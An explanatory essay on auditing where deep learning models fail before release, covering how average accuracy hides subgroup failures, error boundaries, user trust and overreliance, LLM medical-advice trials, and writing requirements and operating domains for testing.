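# Auditing where a deep learning model fails before non-experts use it

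## What a model's limits are and why an average score hides them

A deep learning model is a computer program that has learned a task, such as recognising faces or summarising articles, from many examples. Before release, its makers usually test it on new examples and publish the share it gets right. That share can be high even if the model fails repeatedly in one kind of situation, such as in poor light or when a question is oddly worded. An audit is a structured examination, before release, of when and how a model is likely to fail. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the word in this sense. The audit should end with a statement of the model's limits, which are the conditions under which people may use it, such as the lighting, camera angle or type of question.

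Deep learning models need this kind of examination because, unlike ordinary software, they don't follow instructions that a programmer wrote. A model is a network of small processing units in layers, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. It takes in an example and produces an answer, and when the answer is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve later answers. An image model learns which features to detect this way, without an engineer picking them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

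Usually nobody has written down exactly what a model must do. *CAMUS* (2019), a paper on checking perception systems by proof, notes that most applications have no formal specification and that a learning algorithm does not build a model to satisfy one. It is hard to see how an image classifier could have a complete specification, since nobody can define a cat in pixels. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) accepts that a complete specification is out of reach and recommends partial ones, which state some conditions that a correct model must meet.

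*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a network that tells dogs from cats. When it labels a cat as a dog, an engineer cannot repair a faulty line of code, because the error lies somewhere in a multitude of parameters whose individual meanings nobody knows. Training fitted those parameters to get as many of the training pictures right as possible, which doesn't guarantee that the network will get other pictures right. *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) concludes that nobody can know in advance which factors will make a deep model fail, and that failures often come to light only after release. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a driving system that copes with a complex intersection may still fail in a simpler scene, so human intuition about what is difficult doesn't help much in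 predicting failures.

### Failure, and the average that hides it

Sagar and colleagues define failure in a way that fits almost any model. Someone first chooses a scoring function *m*, which gives a number to an output. Then they compare the score of the output people wanted with the score of the output the model produced, under some set of conditions *C*. The model fails under *C* if the gap Δ between the two scores is larger than a threshold ε:

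$$\Delta\big(m(y_{\text{human}}),\ m(y)\mid C\big) > \epsilon$$

For a model that predicts a quantity, the gap can be the average squared error. For one that generates images from text prompts, people might score image quality and gender bias together, and *C* might combine the profession in the prompt with the grammatical mistakes in it. Under this definition, people choose *m*, *C* and ε, so two auditors can disagree about whether the same model fails without either making an error.

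In an invented example, a classifier decides whether a photo shows a person. Its designer tests it on 1,000 photos and counts 50 errors.

| Test photos | Number | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 10 | 98.9% |
| Night | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

A correct label scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model's score is its average over the photos in question. The gap is the difference between that average and 1, the score of the labels people wanted. The model scores 0.60 at night, a gap of 0.40, and by day the gap is about 0.01. If the people responsible set the threshold for the gap at 0.10, the model fails at night but passes by day. Over the whole test set the gap is 0.05, which is under the threshold, so anyone who looks only at that number will pass the model.

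The overall figure depends on the mix of photos in the test set as well as on the model, because it is a weighted average: 0.9 × 98.9% + 0.1 × 60% = 95%. Night photos count for a tenth of the figure because they make up a tenth of the test set. That share may be unrelated to how common night photos will be in real use or how much harm an error on one does. If half the photos in real use are taken after dark, the same model is right 79.4% of the time. On a night shift, it is right 60% of the time.

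Errors tend to cluster, so an average score does more harm than it would if they fell at random. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes a method that ranks unseen images by a risk score. Across several datasets and types of network, the riskiest fifth of the images contained well over a fifth of the errors. In medical imaging, this problem is called hidden stratification. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that has high overall accuracy but consistently misses a rare, aggressive type of cancer. *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) describes a hypothetical diagnostic system with the same 95% score as the photo classifier, but most of its errors fall on one under-represented group of patients, which makes it unreliable for them.

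Automatic braking in cars shows a similar gap between day and night. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compares cars that brake automatically for pedestrians with cars that don't. Across all light conditions, the equipped cars had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes, but the study found no difference at night on roads without streetlights. It measured whole vehicles, including sensors and brakes, so the result doesn't isolate a recognition model, but it does show that a good average can hide a condition in which the benefit disappears.

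The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the face-recognition algorithm that UK police use to search custody photos. The testers ran 3,513 searches for people whose picture was among about 180,000 reference images, and 3,914 for people whose picture was not. With the similarity required for a match set at 0.8, the algorithm found the right person in 99.0% of the first group of searches and returned a wrong person in 2.7% of the second. This second rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

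The 5.5% is itself an average of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. An auditor who compared ethnic groups and, separately, men (1.5%) with women (3.8%) would have missed the 9.9%. That figure is based on photos of only 60 women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be some way from it, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Raising the setting to 0.9 removed the wrong matches but created a different disparity. The algorithm then found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects.

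The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this audit states that, at the setting police use, the algorithm returns a true match "in over 99% of searches", and that it is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". Both statements are fair, but the summary gives no figure for any group, so a reader could not tell that the laboratory had measured error rates for different groups that were more than a hundred times apart.

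### Regions and boundaries

Sagar and colleagues divide conditions into those where the model fails, those where it works, and those their automated search never visited. The failure region is the set of conditions under which the model's error exceeds the agreed threshold, which for the photo classifier includes night. The operating region is the set of conditions under which tests or proofs show that the model meets its requirement, such as ordinary daylight. All other conditions make up the untested region. If none of the 1,000 photos shows fog, the audit has no evidence about how the model performs in fog.

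People easily treat untested conditions as safe ones. In its standard tests, IIHS dressed the pedestrian dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, and a Honda CR-V earned an "advanced" rating in the night-time version. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) tested other clothing. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, like those road workers wear to be seen by drivers, the CR-V did not slow down at all, whatever the street lighting, and neither did a Mazda CX-5. A Subaru Forester stopped in nearly every run. With a dummy in white, the Honda braked better under weak street lighting than under lighting twice as strong, which an engineer probably would not have predicted without testing.

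A model's error boundary separates the inputs it gets right from the inputs it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) define it as a function that assigns true or false to each input according to whether the model's output is correct. They warn against confusing it with the decision boundary, which separates one answer from another. The photo classifier's decision boundary runs between the photos it labels "person" and those it labels "no person", with correct and incorrect labels on both sides. An engineer can trace the decision boundary using only the model, but also needs the right answers to trace the error boundary.

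One common way to harden a model is to train it on inputs altered slightly to push them over the decision boundary. Sagar and colleagues examined a model trained this way and found that it had become more robust near its decision boundaries but still failed at points further away.

The error boundary is also different from the edge of the failure region. The classifier gets 60 of its 100 night photos right. All night photos are in the failure region because a 40% error rate is too high, but the error boundary runs between the 60 photos the classifier gets right and the 40 it gets wrong. Nobody may be able to describe where that boundary lies.

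### Unfamiliar inputs

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements showing that a model can make correct predictions outside its training data. An auditor therefore can't find where a model fails just by finding out what the training set contained and marking everything else as dangerous. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) states that "a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set". That is true when the right answer is not among the answers the model can give, as when someone shows a frog to a network trained to recognize only cats and dogs, but it is not true in general.

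A network trained on small pictures of things like cats, ships and trucks labelled 93.7% of the original test pictures correctly. As the pictures were made brighter in steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and finally 37.9%. No step clearly marks where the pictures become unfamiliar, so any cut-off is somebody's choice. The network still labelled more than a third of the brightest pictures correctly, and it got 127 of its own 50,000 training pictures wrong, even though no input could be more familiar.

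Guérin and colleagues then asked how much protection a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would give. They could simulate one because they knew which pictures came from the original source. In 18 experiments, the unfamiliar pictures belonged to classes the network had never learned, which should be the easiest case. In most of these, the perfect detector still let through more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar pictures. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar pictures were brightened, blurred or deliberately manipulated versions of known classes, and it also rejected many correct answers. The exact percentages depend on how many unfamiliar pictures the experimenters mixed in, but the detector misses errors on familiar pictures and rejects correct answers on unfamiliar ones whatever the mix.

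According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), many real detectors have a further weakness, because they measure whether an input produces an unusual pattern inside the model or an unconfident prediction, rather than whether the input is new. An auditor therefore has to distinguish an input's novelty from the model's confidence and its correctness, and judge failure by correctness. The photo classifier may do badly on night photos even after training on thousands of them.

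### Who takes part in an audit

Bharadhwaj and colleagues, whose system AuditAI works by mathematical proof, took inspiration from failure mode and effects analysis. In that older engineering method, people examine a system before it enters service, list the ways it can fail and work out what each failure would cause. Few parts of a deep network have a known function, so its auditors mostly list conditions of the input instead.

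An audit also differs from an explanation of a single output, which relates that output to features of the input. An explanation might show that the classifier missed a pedestrian in one photo because it relied on the glare of a street lamp. That can help an engineer, but it doesn't show whether the model misses 1% or 40% of pedestrians at night. Nushi and colleagues ask "When does the system fail?" and answer the question for groups of similar inputs.

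In the scheme of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, a designer trains the model, and an auditor checks it against a list of requirements and sends it back if it misses one. The user receives the model with a sheet that states the range within which it passed. Sagar and colleagues add lawmakers, policymakers and insurers, who neither build nor operate the model but still need to know what it can do. The insurance industry has already acted on such results. IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) reports that the institute and a sister organisation petitioned American regulators to require automatic emergency braking that works for pedestrians at night, because more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads.

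The British face-recognition case had all these parties, and some of them learned the result late. The company Cognitec made the algorithm, the Home Office bought it and commissioned the test, the National Physical Laboratory ran the test, and police forces run about 25,000 searches a month. Police had been searching the database by face since 2013, with an upgrade in 2021, but the laboratory's findings date from October 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection, was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police, yet it learned of the bias only in the week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Elected police and crime commissioners, who answer to the public for their forces, then had to interpret the findings. Preston, Lowe and colleagues wrote in *APCC statement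 on facial recognition evaluation report* that in some circumstances the tool was more likely to match Black and Asian people incorrectly than white people. They also remarked that "the language is technical" in the laboratory's report.

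## Why users need to know when the model fails

When the police algorithm returns a match, an officer's trust in the algorithm affects whether they believe it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on why people rely on automatic systems too much or too little. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the act of using the system. An operator can trust a system without relying on it, for example when there is no time to switch it on.

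People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Researchers use "misuse" for relying on automation that isn't up to the job and "disuse" for rejecting capable automation.

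### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole. For a user who has to accept or reject one output at a time, calibrated trust has to include both, so that it rises and falls with the model's reliability in each case.

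Suppose a user has read that the photo classifier is 95% accurate and trusts it that much on every photo. The user will then trust it far too much on photos taken at night and slightly too little on photos taken by day.

A general inclination to trust machines doesn't seem to be why people miss their failures. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%. Lee and See guess that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

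*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as relying on a language model beyond its capabilities, either by accepting wrong outputs or by handing over decisions that people should have kept. For any model, overreliance means accepting an output where the model is not reliable enough to justify it. Someone who accepts the classifier's label for a night photo without looking at the photo has over-relied, even if the label turns out to be right. Accepting one of its rare wrong labels by day is just bad luck, because the user had good reason to accept it.

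Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 reported AI incidents, and counted an incident as overreliance only when all three agreed. The number of overreliance incidents grew between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and remained a substantial share of the total. Incident reports can't show how often people over-rely on AI in ordinary use, because nobody reports overreliance that did no harm.

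### The assembly-line game

Bansal and colleagues built a game in which the only useful skill is knowing when the AI is wrong. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours pass along an assembly line, and the player labels each one as defective or not. An AI system called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which labels the object without Marvin. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The experimenters chose at random which objects counted as defective, so players could not learn to spot defects themselves.

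Twenty-five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played each version of the game for an average of $20 an hour. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who were trying but never worked out Marvin's errors, so the results may slightly overstate how well people learn.

The payoffs fix how reliable Marvin must be before accepting makes sense. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting earns on average

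$$4p - 16(1-p) = 20p - 16$$

cents. That is more than zero only if *p* is above 0.8, so the break-even point is 80%. In general, if a correct answer gains *G*, a wrong one loses *L* and checking costs nothing, the break-even point is *L*/(*G* + *L*). When checking takes effort worth 1 cent, the point in this game falls to 75%.

With the same payoffs, the 1,000 photos from the invented classifier test give these results:

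| What the user does | Day, 900 photos | Night, 100 photos | Average per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 3,400 cents | −400 cents | 3.0 cents |
| Accepts by day, overrides at night | 3,400 cents | 0 | 3.4 cents |
| Overrides every label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows exactly which labels are wrong | 3,560 cents | 240 cents | 3.8 cents |

A user who knows only that overall accuracy is 95%, well above 80%, accepts every label and loses an average of 4 cents on each night photo. A user who knows that the classifier is unreliable at night can override its labels then, which raises average earnings from 3.0 to 3.4 cents a photo, half the gain that perfect knowledge of the error boundary would bring. A user who overrides every label after a bad night does much worse than one who accepts them all. If half the photos were taken at night, accepting every label would lose about 0.1 cents a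 photo, while overriding only at night would still earn 1.9.

Whether users should rely on a model's labels depends as much on the cost of an error as on the model's accuracy. If a wrong label cost 400 cents, the same classifier would need an accuracy of 99.0% to break even. Its daytime accuracy is 98.9%, so the user should then check every photo.

### Learning where a model errs

Players learned from experience, and their choices came closer to the best possible ones over the rounds. Bansal and colleagues followed one worker whose Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice about small blue ones, and lost money on those too. She learned to override it on the blue ones, made another mistake on a red one, and only then worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of her mistakes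 came before round 45. Other players can make the opposite error of distrusting Marvin on all small objects, and so reject good advice.

Simple error boundaries were easier to learn. Players scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because players had more possible patterns to consider.

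The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. In three versions, Marvin was always right outside the pattern and wrong 100%, 85% or 70% of the time inside it. The share of players choosing the best action rose over time in these versions, but more slowly when the errors were less regular. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the pattern and 15% outside it, and the share stayed near 50%. The payoffs help explain this result. Accepting Marvin's answer outside the pattern was still the best action, but it earned only 1 cent on average, and players who accepted lost 16 cents each time Marvin was wrong.

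The photo classifier's errors are also irregular, since it makes a few by day and gets most night photos right. At night, a user learning by trial and error would see three successes for every two failures, and could easily take the failures for chance. An auditor can estimate the night error rate by counting the failures in 100 labelled night photos.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate systems can produce different results when people use them, and that developers should sometimes give up a little accuracy for errors that users can predict. For example, suppose a rival to the classifier makes no errors by day but gets 70 of the 100 night photos wrong, for an overall accuracy of 93%. Users who accept every answer earn 2.6 cents a photo with the rival and 3.0 with the original. Users who know to override the model at night earn 3.6 cents with the rival and 3.4 with the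 original. The less accurate model is better only for users who know where it fails, and an update that moves the errors can make that knowledge out of date.

### How people misjudge models

Real users bring expectations to an AI system, whereas Marvin's players started the game with no particular reason to expect anything of it. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The experimenters chose AI and human partners with similar accuracy on each topic.

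Participants who never saw their partner's real scores rated an AI partner 3.0 points above themselves on average, and a human partner 0.8 points above. Feedback only partly corrected this. Estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. After 16 sets, participants still rated accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

To find out whether people expect strength in one subject to carry over to another, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by the test-taker's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. They applied it to the scores participants guessed:

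$$\theta_{ij} = a_{ij} - d_j$$

Here *a* is the ability that participant *i* attributes to the partner on the topic of question set *j*, *d* is how hard the participant thinks the set is for that partner, and θ determines the guessed score. Participants attributed different abilities to an AI on different topics, but these abilities were much more strongly correlated than the ones they attributed to a person. When they found that an AI partner was weak, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had been underestimating it.

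Someone who has watched the photo classifier do well during the day would probably expect the same at night, for the same reason. Trivia is a narrow test, though, and the experiment took place in January 2023, when most people had little experience with chatbots. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a more recent study of health information, cites research showing that many people still overestimate what language models can do. It also cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used such tools for health information or advice in the past year.

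Users can also trust a model too little after seeing it fail. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) paired experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft 2 with an AI helper that they had deliberately made to fail in about a third of the rounds. After a few failures, some players called it terrible and were reluctant to use it at all. Others rejected correct explanations of a failure because no human would fail that way, or decided that the helper was "scared of the big enemies". Players who came to understand the failures, with the help of explanations, could work around them instead of just switching the helper off. If it failed whenever an enemy stood in a certain corner, they lured the enemy out of the corner. Similarly, a user who knows that the photo classifier fails at night could turn on a light.

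When one AI system fails, users may come to doubt other systems too. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) found in four experiments that people who saw an AI make an error extended their doubts more widely than people who saw a human make a comparable one, seemingly because they believed AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how strongly people react to errors. Each of their 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. The errors were always in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

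If the tool kept succeeding as often as it had in the demonstration, that chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, so doubts about their skill could explain the low first bid. But if they had discounted the other two values by the same proportion, they would have bid 21 and 15 cents. They noticed the errors but reacted too weakly, which Lee and See call poor resolution.

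Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could well be chance. They suggest that people's willingness to use a model depends on whether its failures match what they already expect and how clearly they can see the pattern. People readily rely on a calculator, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it does. By this reasoning, users should easily grasp that a classifier is weak at night, since people also see badly in the dark. There isn't much evidence yet on which patterns users find hardest, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a July conference paper, notes that little earlier research has compared them.

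### When people ask a model for medical advice

All of these experiments used games or low-stakes tasks. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to real use. Three doctors wrote ten stories about someone falling ill at home and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers gave the stories to 1,298 adults in the UK. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

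Given the full stories directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

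Some of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes one participant who did not mention how bad the pain was, where it was or how often it came, details that would have pointed to gallstones. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, and about half of those suggestions were missing from the final answers.

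Participants were poor at telling good suggestions from bad. About 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions participants finally listed, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident", but another held back a symptom and used it later to check what the model had suggested. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

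Tests without people would have missed most of this. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while its users scored under 20% on the matching story. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results hardly predicted which stories people would find difficult.

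The trial ran in autumn 2024, and participants knew they weren't really ill. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them will do better. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Star that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question, which should help when users leave out symptoms. But *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) compared 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement in the newer ones, with the best model right 74% of the time.

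*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluates a health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions as emergencies, but it rated 52% of the emergencies in the test as less urgent than they were. It told patients with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. A user who saw it handle a stroke correctly would have no reason to suspect these errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of the measured failure to the test's exam-style format. If so, the test overstates the danger to someone typing an ordinary message, but that would not show that users can tell good advice from bad.

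### Certification as a substitute

The main objection to this argument is that people trust aircraft and medicines without knowing how they fail. Few passengers could explain what makes a wing stall. If a regulator certified models in the same way, users could rely on experts to know when a model fails.

Lee and See point out that people trust engineers because of the profession's education and regulation, without knowing how good any particular engineer is. The Oxford team behind the medical trial, quoted in the Australian magazine mivision (2026), calls for AI systems to be tested with diverse, real users, just as new medicines go through clinical trials. Large trials of this kind are feasible. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* randomly assigned 103 clusters of clinical officers to work with or without a language model, and analysed 9,347 patient visits.

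But in aviation and medicine, somebody still knows a product's limits. Pilots decide for their passengers when to trust the autopilot, and the A320 crashed when its pilots decided wrongly. Regulators approve a medicine for particular illnesses and doses, and a doctor or pharmacist usually checks that the patient fits. Passengers and patients don't have to judge each case of using a certified product, because other people keep its use within the range that the tests covered.

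A certificate can therefore replace the user's judgement if the model is above the break-even point in every condition where it will be used, and something other than the user prevents its use elsewhere. A calculator meets this standard without supervision because it is reliable throughout and, as Ibrahim and colleagues add, its errors usually do little harm. The photo classifier could meet it if a light sensor switched it off at dusk. Without the sensor, a certificate for daylight use helps only users who read it and stop relying on the model after dark. A certificate that stated the average accuracy of 95% would be worse than none if it led users to accept the night labels.

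Users must still judge each case when nobody can control what goes into the model, or when they have information the model lacks. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows a patient isn't taking prescribed medication, which the patient's electronic record may not show. Chatbot users can type anything, and only they know which symptoms they left out. The Honda CR-V's automatic braking did not slow the car for reflective strips despite its good rating, so a driver approaching roadworks at night still has to be ready to brake.

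## Deciding what counts as failure and which conditions to test

Before running any test, auditors have to decide what counts as a failure and which conditions to try, and they won't find failures under conditions they leave out. For example, the Honda CR-V could earn a good rating for braking at night because the standard test had no dummy in reflective strips.

### Writing a requirement

A requirement consists of a score, a threshold and the range of conditions in which the model must meet the threshold. "At least 95% correct for head angles up to 30 degrees" has all three parts. Without the head angles, nobody could tell whether a face-recognition model that fails at 40 degrees violates the requirement. A mathematical proof needs the same parts in formal notation. "At least 90% correct by day and at night" could let the photo classifier pass, because it can be read as a requirement on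 overall accuracy, which is 95%. Repeating the threshold for each condition, as in "at least 90% correct by day, and at least 90% correct at night", rules out that reading.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, uses the example of an automated car that must recognise stop signs. The model must detect a sign in its correct location in 95% of the video frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Another requirement limits false detections, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. Its wording is that the model "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that in more than 99% of the frames without a sign, the model must report none, but the literal wording allows false detections in 99% of those frames.

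The 95% figure comes from reasoning about harm. Safety analysts decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, then divide by the number of signs a car passes in that distance. If they allowed one miss and the car passed 100 signs, the acceptable chance of missing each sign would be 1%. The car films each sign in many frames, so the designers work out in how many of them it must detect the sign to react safely. The 80-metre figure follows from the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road.

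The requirement should limit missed signs as well as missed frames. A model could detect the sign in 95% of frames and still miss every frame of one sign in twenty, and the car would then drive through that sign. This is plausible because fog or a damaged sign affects all the frames at once. Missing one frame in twenty of every sign would give the same score but would hardly matter.

### Who sets the threshold

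The break-even point from the assembly-line game, *L*/(*G* + *L*), gives a minimum threshold. A threshold of 90% implies that a wrong answer loses nine times as much as a correct one gains. Misses and false alarms usually cause different losses, so each needs its own threshold.

Engineers can say what accuracy is achievable, but they have no special authority on how much harm is acceptable. The organisation responsible for the model's use should set the threshold for failure after hearing from the people who would be harmed by the model's errors. It should do so before anyone sees the test results, so that the team can't pick a threshold it knows the model will pass.

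In practice the decision is much looser. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners who build machine-learning systems for companies and public organisations such as hospitals. The interviewers described a model that an intern had trained on photos from the web to tell blind people what kind of room they are in, and asked whether it was ready for release.

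The researchers found that deciding what counted as failure was subjective and followed no standard. One participant wanted as much accuracy as possible, and another demanded over 95% because blind people's safety was at stake. Others would have compared the model with existing ones or with how often people agree, or asked the business what was good enough. None of the participants had a precise way to judge how severe a failure was, or when to accept more failures of one kind in exchange for fewer of another.

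Participants also overlooked the conditions in which the model would be used. The web photos were bright and showed fancy rooms, whereas blind users would photograph ordinary homes with simple cameras. Only two participants worried about how the model would cope with such changes. Three-quarters of the more experienced participants discussed looking for hidden failures only when the interviewers prompted them. People may be more careful at work than in an hour-long conversation about an invented case, but the case description contained strong hints about the mismatch.

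Balayn and colleagues ask for more guidance rather than one standard procedure, because the right process depends on the use. Writing down a requirement is compatible with that, since each team can choose its own numbers but has to state them.

### Where the conditions come from

The first conditions to test come from the model's intended use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that regulators ask what task a system supports, which decisions it may influence, and what it should not be used for.

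Engineers of automated vehicles record a system's intended use as an operational design domain, or operating domain for short. It lists the conditions they designed the system for, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. The operating region can differ from the operating domain because it depends on evidence. If the photo classifier's designer intends it for day and night, both are in its operating domain, but only day is in its operating region.

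Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that aviation engineers define one set of operating conditions for the whole system and a more detailed set for the model inside it. The two sets can differ. In Hawkins's car, for example, other software can reject images that are too dark before they reach the model. Car engineers use "operational design domain" for the system's conditions, while EASA uses it for the model's.

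Past incidents can suggest test conditions that designers might not think of. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) lists 210 variables for describing road scenarios, drawn from American records of fatal crashes and other sources. Where lane markings are missing, an automated car may follow the vehicle in front. The crash records include drivers who swerve, which led the researchers to ask what happens if the car follows one of them. But the records don't separate human drivers from automated ones, so they may be little help in finding conditions that confuse only a machine.

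Domain experts can suggest difficult combinations of conditions. In Hawkins's example, the testers took experts' advice and added images that combine fog, low light and a partly hidden sign, which human drivers or earlier automated systems had found hard.

People affected by a model know things that engineers and experts may not think of. Road workers could have told a tester that they wear reflective strips, and blind people know how their own photos tend to turn out. Users may also dispute the labels. One practitioner interviewed by Balayn and colleagues pointed out that what counts as a kitchen or a dining room depends on the person and the culture.

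### Hazards nobody has listed

The list will be incomplete however many people contribute. The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise when no part is broken, for example because a camera can't cope with glare. It applies to systems ranging from driver assistance to full automation, and covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee but not deliberate abuse.

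The standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the designers know about them. Night is a known hazardous scenario for the photo classifier now that its designer has counted the errors. Reflective strips were presumably an unknown hazardous scenario for the CR-V until IIHS tried them. Designers look for unknown hazards through analysis, road tests and simulation. After finding one, they can change the system or restrict its use, then test whether the remedy works.

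Becker and colleagues applied the standard's 2019 predecessor to an automated motorway driving system. They identified 59 possible triggers of hazardous behaviour from the limits of sensors and software, and 22 from foreseeable misuse. They worked entirely on paper, so each trigger is a hypothesis to test. The industry experts they interviewed thought that finding every unknown hazard was unlikely. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, manufacturers therefore have to show that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter further hazardous ones.

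Standards specific to AI are still developing. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which Hawkins's example illustrates, covers machine learning in cars but not the details of deep networks, and ISO already plans to revise it. In aviation, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a new draft of its guidance in June 2026. Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems, and they expected a first industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, later that year.

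### Too many combinations

Conditions can do more harm together than separately, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Three conditions at five levels each, such as light, camera angle and distance, give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, and six conditions give 15,625. The photo classifier's 1,000 test photos could supply eight for each of the 125 combinations, but would leave at least 14,625 of the 15,625 without a photo.

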